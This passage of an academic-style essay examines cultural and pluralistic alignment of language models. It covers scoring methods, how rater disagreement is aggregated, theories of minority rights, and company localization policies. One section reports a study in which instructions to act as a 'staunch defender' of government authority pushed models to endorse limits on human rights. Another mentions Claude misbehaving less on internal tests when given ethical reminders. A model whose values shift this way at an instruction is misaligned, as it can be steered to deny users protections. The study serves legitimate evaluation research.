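Suppose that 70 per cent of adults in a country think grown children must take ageing parents into their homes, and 30 per cent think they need not. Developers adapt three models to this country. The first always gives the majority's view. The second gives each view as often as adults hold it, so seven in ten of its answers support the duty. The third describes the disagreement and gives each side's reasons and rough share of the population.

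Zhang and colleagues scored models by comparing each answer with one respondent's. Scored this way, the first model would match a randomly chosen adult 70 per cent of the time. The second would match only 58 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), although it reproduces the national split exactly. When nothing in the question reveals who holds which view, a model therefore scores best by always giving the majority answer. This may partly explain why variety fell in their experiment. A score that compares whole distributions, like that of Czolgowski and Iyasele, would rank the second model first. Neither score applies to the third, because it does not pick an option.

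Matching the distribution does little for an individual user. Someone who asks the second model a question once hears one view, effectively picked at random, with no hint that many of their compatriots disagree. A perfect match can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equal groups, where 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other favour some option. A model that attributed each group's views to the other would still get the overall figure of 50 per cent right.

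The third model comes closest to what Taylor asks for, because the user hears reasons and can weigh them. But its developers still have to decide which positions to include and how to word them, and a user who wanted advice may get a lecture. Judging parity of participation also requires knowing who holds each view, which the percentages don't show. If daughters do most of the caring and make up most of the 30 per cent, the first model's answer implies that their objection is foreign to their own culture. The third model would have to mention who does the caring, or its balanced summary would omit what matters most to these daughters.

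Wu and Bodhwani call the second model's aim distributional pluralism and the third model's Overton pluralism. They add steerable pluralism, in which a model adopts whatever perspective someone specifies. Of the 29 studies that met their strictest criteria, only four pursued Overton pluralism, and none of the four examined countries or social groups separately. So researchers have done little to test whether a model can fairly explain a disagreement within a particular culture.

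### Combining people's ratings

Developers face a similar choice when they train a model on ratings, because raters disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's replies to prompts about gender. The researchers collected 27,375 ratings of qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. About three people rated each reply, and they disagreed in 85 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in five ways.

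| Ratings used for training | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each reply | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than following the majority did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative and that including more perspectives can make a model safer. The result gives less support to minority representation than this suggests, because the experiment measured toxicity, not whether the models reflected anyone's views. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it merges everyone's judgement into one number, the practice Engelmann and Susser criticise. Requiring full agreement also meant discarding most of the replies,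 so the models trained that way had much less to learn from.

The experiment does show that a seemingly technical decision about combining ratings can change a model's behaviour considerably. Who did the rating also mattered. Men judged the same replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings became less toxic than models trained on men's. Conservatives found the replies more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black raters found them more so than White raters did. A developer who set out to match "American values" would have to choose among these groups or decide how to combine their ratings.

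### Thick description

*Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) argues that scores cannot capture cultural alignment. It borrows "thick description" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who contrasted a twitch with a wink. The eyelid moves the same way in both, but a wink is a deliberate message that only makes sense to people who share a code. The paper calls for models to convey this kind of meaning as well as correct facts.

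Orlowski and colleagues set three conditions for cultural alignment. A model must adequately represent a specific cultural context, since nobody can capture a whole culture. It must be able to express layers of meaning, such as the respect or hierarchy that a form of address implies. Its answer must also fit the context and intention of the user's prompt. Because this last condition depends on the user, they conclude that alignment is a property of particular interactions and that a general benchmark cannot establish it. They recommend ethnographic methods, such as analysing how people use a model in real situations and collecting feedback from users of different backgrounds.

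This is closer to the patient study that Taylor describes. In the invented country, an ethnographer might discover that "taking parents in" means one thing to families who share a courtyard and another to tenants in a two-room flat, a difference that a yes-or-no question would miss. But Orlowski and colleagues' proposal is untested, and it would be slow and expensive for a company that serves people of many cultures and often releases new models. It also does not answer all of Engelmann and Susser's objections. Ethnographers too must choose whom to listen to, and a rich, sympathetic account of a family hierarchy can still help to keep its lowest-ranked members subordinate.

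## Which groups could claim an adapted model, and what could they not demand?

A model can explain a group's customs fairly even if its developer gives the group no control over the explanation. Kymlicka's three kinds of rights (self-government, polyethnic rights and special representation) suggest what the group might ask for instead. He never applied them to AI, so what follows is a reconstruction.

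In AI, self-government would mean a community controlling its own model, or the data that developers use to train one. The community could decide which texts and recordings to release, who may use them and how the model answers questions about its customs.

Polyethnic rights would become accommodations within a model that everyone shares. Suppose a model normally adds a warning about animal welfare when someone asks how to slaughter a sheep. The developer could drop the warning for a halal or kosher butcher, much as many states exempt ritual slaughter from their rules on stunning animals.

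Special representation would become a guaranteed voice in writing the model's specification or in choosing the people who rate its answers.

### Does the ranking of groups survive?

Kymlicka gives national minorities stronger claims than immigrants because he distinguishes conquest from migration. People don't become chatbot users through either, and nobody forces them to use one. Taken literally, his theory would therefore treat all users like immigrants, who may ask only for accommodations. The Maori would then have no stronger claim on an AI company than Korean immigrants in Auckland.

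Past injustice is a better basis for Indigenous claims than the fact that developers copied Indigenous people's texts from the internet without asking. That copying may look more like conquest than migration, but the comparison is weak because copying a people's texts doesn't take them away, as conquest takes land. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theorists who base Indigenous claims on past injustice, including the destruction of cultural practices. If a state once suppressed a people's language, that people probably has less written text today, so models serve that people less well. On this argument the state owes a remedy, such as paying for new recordings, and the AI company's duty is less clear.

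The ranking still holds in public institutions. If a First Nation in Canada runs its own schools, its right to govern them includes choosing an AI model for its pupils. Immigrants mostly share the state's schools, so they can ask for accommodations in the model the state has chosen.

Kymlicka's ranking of groups mostly doesn't apply to models that people use at home. A diaspora that trains its own model takes nobody's land, so his later argument about colonising territory gives no reason to object. His theory could still justify ranking groups that ask for public money to build a model.

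### Models that communities control

Te Hiku Media, a Maori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built speech-recognition software for the Maori language from recordings that speakers contributed. It licenses the data on terms meant to keep the benefits with Maori people. This is close to self-government in Kymlicka's sense, although transcription software, unlike a chatbot, does not have to take a position on marriage or religion.

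Most communities could not train a large general model from scratch, but they can adapt an existing one. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2024) gives the example of UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda Health made by further training Meta's Llama 2 on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Kiswahili. Jacaranda, which is building a digital maternal health service in East Africa, then trained the model to answer questions on health care, farming and other local topics. It could do this only because Meta had published Llama 2 for others to download. UlizaLlama is not a case of minority self-government, since a health organisation made it and Kiswahili is a national language in Kenya and Tanzania.

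### Governments as customers

In February 2026 OpenAI published *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, its policy on localization, the adaptation of one general model to the language, law and norms of a country or community. According to OpenAI, few countries can develop the most advanced models themselves, and governments want to build systems with the company. OpenAI was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods, and was exploring pilots with other countries.

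Some limits, which OpenAI calls red lines, are the same everywhere. OpenAI will not let anyone use its models for severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance, or for exclusion, manipulation or "undermining human autonomy". It also commits to protecting privacy. For its own consumer products, OpenAI says localization may change a model's language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why.

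OpenAI writes about countries, governments and citizens, but not about minorities within a country. Estonians are a tiny share of the world's AI users, so globally they look like a minority that needs protection, but in Estonia they are the majority and there is a large Russian-speaking minority. An assistant built around the national curriculum could serve Russian-speaking students badly if it worked less well in Russian, or if it presented the Soviet period without mentioning how their families remember it.

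OpenAI has not reported any such problem in the pilot. But the arrangement itself creates a risk, because the government negotiates for the whole country and, in Kymlicka's theory, minorities need protection from the government most. A company could reduce the risk by consulting minority schools separately or by letting them adapt their own version.

Kymlicka's categories also fit this minority awkwardly. Many Russian speakers in Estonia descend from people who moved there from elsewhere in the Soviet Union and became a minority when Estonia regained its independence. They are neither a conquered people nor ordinary immigrants, so his theory does not make clear whether they could claim control of an assistant or only accommodations in the national one.

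### A voice but no vote

Anthropic has approached cultural groups more directly. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes the talks "might inform" Claude's constitution, the values it trains Claude to embody and the behaviours it tests. The document mentions no vote or binding role for the participants.

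Kymlicka's special representation would require more than inviting people to advise. A group with guaranteed seats in a legislature is sure to be present when the legislature votes, even if it loses. Anthropic decides whom to invite and what to do with their advice, and the people it invites don't have to answer to the group whose tradition they represent. A scholar of Islam, for example, may know the tradition well without speaking for Muslims who use Claude.

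The talks also have a different purpose, which is to help Anthropic learn how good character forms. Anthropic says that it does not intend to align Claude with any one tradition. One session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests in versions where the reminder was part of its decision process. This is an influence on the model, but it does not address a group's objection to how Claude describes that group's customs.

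### Protecting a group and restricting its members

Kymlicka accepts external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, but not internal restrictions, which limit the basic liberties of the group's own members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of an internal restriction is a Pueblo rule that denies membership to the children of women who marry outside the group.

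The distinction carries over to AI fairly well. A community that keeps its sacred songs out of training data is protecting itself against outsiders, while one that asks for a model that will not tell its daughters how to apply to university is restricting its own members. Kymlicka also holds that a liberal state should not normally force a self-governing minority to give up an internal restriction, except in extreme cases such as slavery. But an AI company that declines to build a model that restricts members in this way is only refusing to help, which is much easier to justify than coercion.

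Susan Okin, an American political philosopher, argued in the essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) that Kymlicka's test misses much of the harm. Many cultures control women mainly at home, through upbringing, marriage and the division of work, so a group can pass a test of formal liberties while its women remain subordinate. In the 1980s, the French government quietly allowed immigrant men to bring several wives into the country. Journalists later interviewed some of the wives, who said they found polygamy in France unbearable. Okin concluded that women, especially younger women, must take part in negotiating any group right, because older women may have come to support the existing order.

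Okin's objection applies with some force to AI models, though Okin did not write about them. People consult chatbots in private about the family matters that most concerned Okin. A model that always advises a young woman to defer to her father adds to the existing pressure on her to obey, even though it leaves her legal rights intact. Companies can also find clergy and community leaders to consult more easily than other members of a group. If these leaders alone decide what counts as their culture's view, the adapted model may strengthen their position within the group. The standard of parity of participation would exclude such a model too, because that standard denies recognition to practices that subordinate some of a group's members.

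### An invented case

In a hypothetical country, most people belong to one religion and a tenth of pupils speak a minority language at home. The government asks an AI company for a school assistant that teaches the national curriculum in the local language and withholds information about leaving the majority religion.

Kymlicka could accept (a), provided pupils who speak the minority language get something comparable. Taylor could accept it for the further reason that a society may, in his view, try to ensure that future generations will want to speak its language. OpenAI would consider it ordinary localization.

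Rule (b) is an internal restriction in Kymlicka's terms, because it stops the country's own young people from learning something they have asked about, though the government might defend it as an external protection against a foreign company's secular defaults. The rule is also one-sided, since a pupil from a minority religion could still find out how to leave that religion.

Taylor would reach the same conclusion for a different reason. The free practice of religion is on his list of fundamental liberties, and liberals have long taken it to include the freedom to stop practising. The government could still have the assistant explain why believers value their faith, but could not have it hide the fact that people leave.

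The answer is less certain under OpenAI's rules. If (b) were only a government's preference, the company could not build it into consumer ChatGPT, because it would change the substance of the facts. A law requiring (b) could allow it to. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that localization must never override the document's binding principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the version of 29 October 2026 with an earlier one and finds the red-line principles unchanged, so the exception very probably still stands.

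A government that wanted (b) could therefore pass a law requiring it. ChatGPT would then have to tell pupils that it was withholding information about leaving the religion because of that law. Pupils would still learn that the information existed, which the government presumably wanted to prevent.

Two other OpenAI commitments might still rule out (b). The first is a ban on undermining human autonomy, which has no exception for local law. Hiding from every pupil that they may leave their religion arguably undermines their autonomy. But OpenAI plans for some omissions that laws require, so it can't think they all violate the ban, and it doesn't explain which ones do. The second commitment is to provide easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", which a pupil could need if their family might turn violent over a loss of faith.

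The protection may be weaker in schools than at home. OpenAI only encourages the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the extra consumer commitments, including those on localization and transparency. ChatGPT Edu, used in the Estonian pilot, is probably one of these subscriptions. OpenAI says users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. In the invented country, however, the same law would apply to the consumer version, and some pupils might have no access to it.

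The 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives an opponent of (b) another argument. According to a German news report, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), it adds principles on social norms and on helping users understand and decide for themselves. A model can hardly help a pupil decide about religion if it hides one of the options.

### Can an instruction change a model's position on rights?

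Written rules protect pupils only if the model follows them. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily models accept that a government may limit people's rights. The researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write 144 scenarios covering 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, varying how severe the limit was and whether there was an emergency. They translated the scenarios into seven other languages, for a total of 1,152, and put them to 11 models. GPT-4.1 then scored each written answer from 1 (strongly rejects the limit) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

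Most models endorsed limits on rights more readily when asked in Chinese or Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5, the most extreme case, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political rights, and accepted limits more readily during natural disasters than during civil unrest.

Instructions had a larger effect. Samway and colleagues told the models to act as a "staunch defender" either of individual rights or of government authority. In English, the average scores under the two instructions differed by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 without an instruction, but came close to 5 when told to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4's score changed least, staying at 2.4.

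Some of these results are less secure than others. Two people who scored a sample of 100 answers agreed exactly on only 56 per cent of them, though they were within one point of each other on 95 per cent. Small differences between languages may therefore mean little, and machine translation may have caused some of them. A shift of three points is too large for scoring disagreements or translation to explain. But the instructions were blunt, and a model told to play an advocate may only be playing the part. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

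Even so, the government in the invented case might get (b) with a short standing instruction instead of retraining a model, unless the developer had trained the model to resist such instructions. The developer would also have to test that resistance in the local language, because Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these instructions better in English than in the other languages tested.

### Are fixed moral rules colonial?

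Varshney, a researcher at IBM, objects to a company setting moral limits for everyone. Varshney compares the companies that control closed models to colonial powers, which replaced the values of the peoples they ruled. In Varshney's view, these companies treat Western moral philosophy as universally correct and leave communities no way to teach a model anything else. Even "helpful" and "harmless", the values that developers often give their models, don't specify whom a model should help or who might be harmed. Varshney makes the same complaint about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Anthropic used in an earlier constitution for Claude.

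Varshney proposes an alternative that draws on Hindu thought, which distinguishes duties common to everyone, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings, from duties that depend on a person's situation. For example, a soldier may believe in non-violence and still kill enemy soldiers in battle. Similarly, Varshney wants a model's values to come from the communities that will use it, and to include values expressed through stories or art as well as commands. Developers would have to publish their models so that communities could retrain them cheaply using low-rank adaptation, which adds a relatively small set of new parameters instead of changing all the existing ones.

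Varshney's requirements would suit a community whose members broadly agree, but they offer less to those who dissent. They give power to the people who build applications without specifying which members of the community those builders must listen to. Duties that depend on a person's situation can also depend on their family and social position. A Dalit (a member of the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy) or a daughter facing an arranged marriage may object to those duties.

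Varshney acknowledges critics who would set Hindu moral philosophy aside because of caste oppression and patriarchal texts, and he reports that Hindu nationalists have misused decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims. He answers, quoting another writer, that Hinduism can do without hierarchies of caste and gender. That may be true, but a community could still train its model on a version of Hinduism that keeps them. The duties common to everyone might give dissenters some protection, since a model that hides the possibility of leaving a religion is hardly truthful. But to enforce those duties, someone would have to set a few moral rules for every model, and Varshney objects when companies do that.

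Open models would help both sides of such a dispute. The government in the invented case could download one, train it to withhold whatever it liked and ignore OpenAI's red lines. People who had left the religion could adapt the same model to answer the questions that the school assistant would not. But the government could put its version in every classroom, while pupils would have to find the other version themselves, possibly at some risk.
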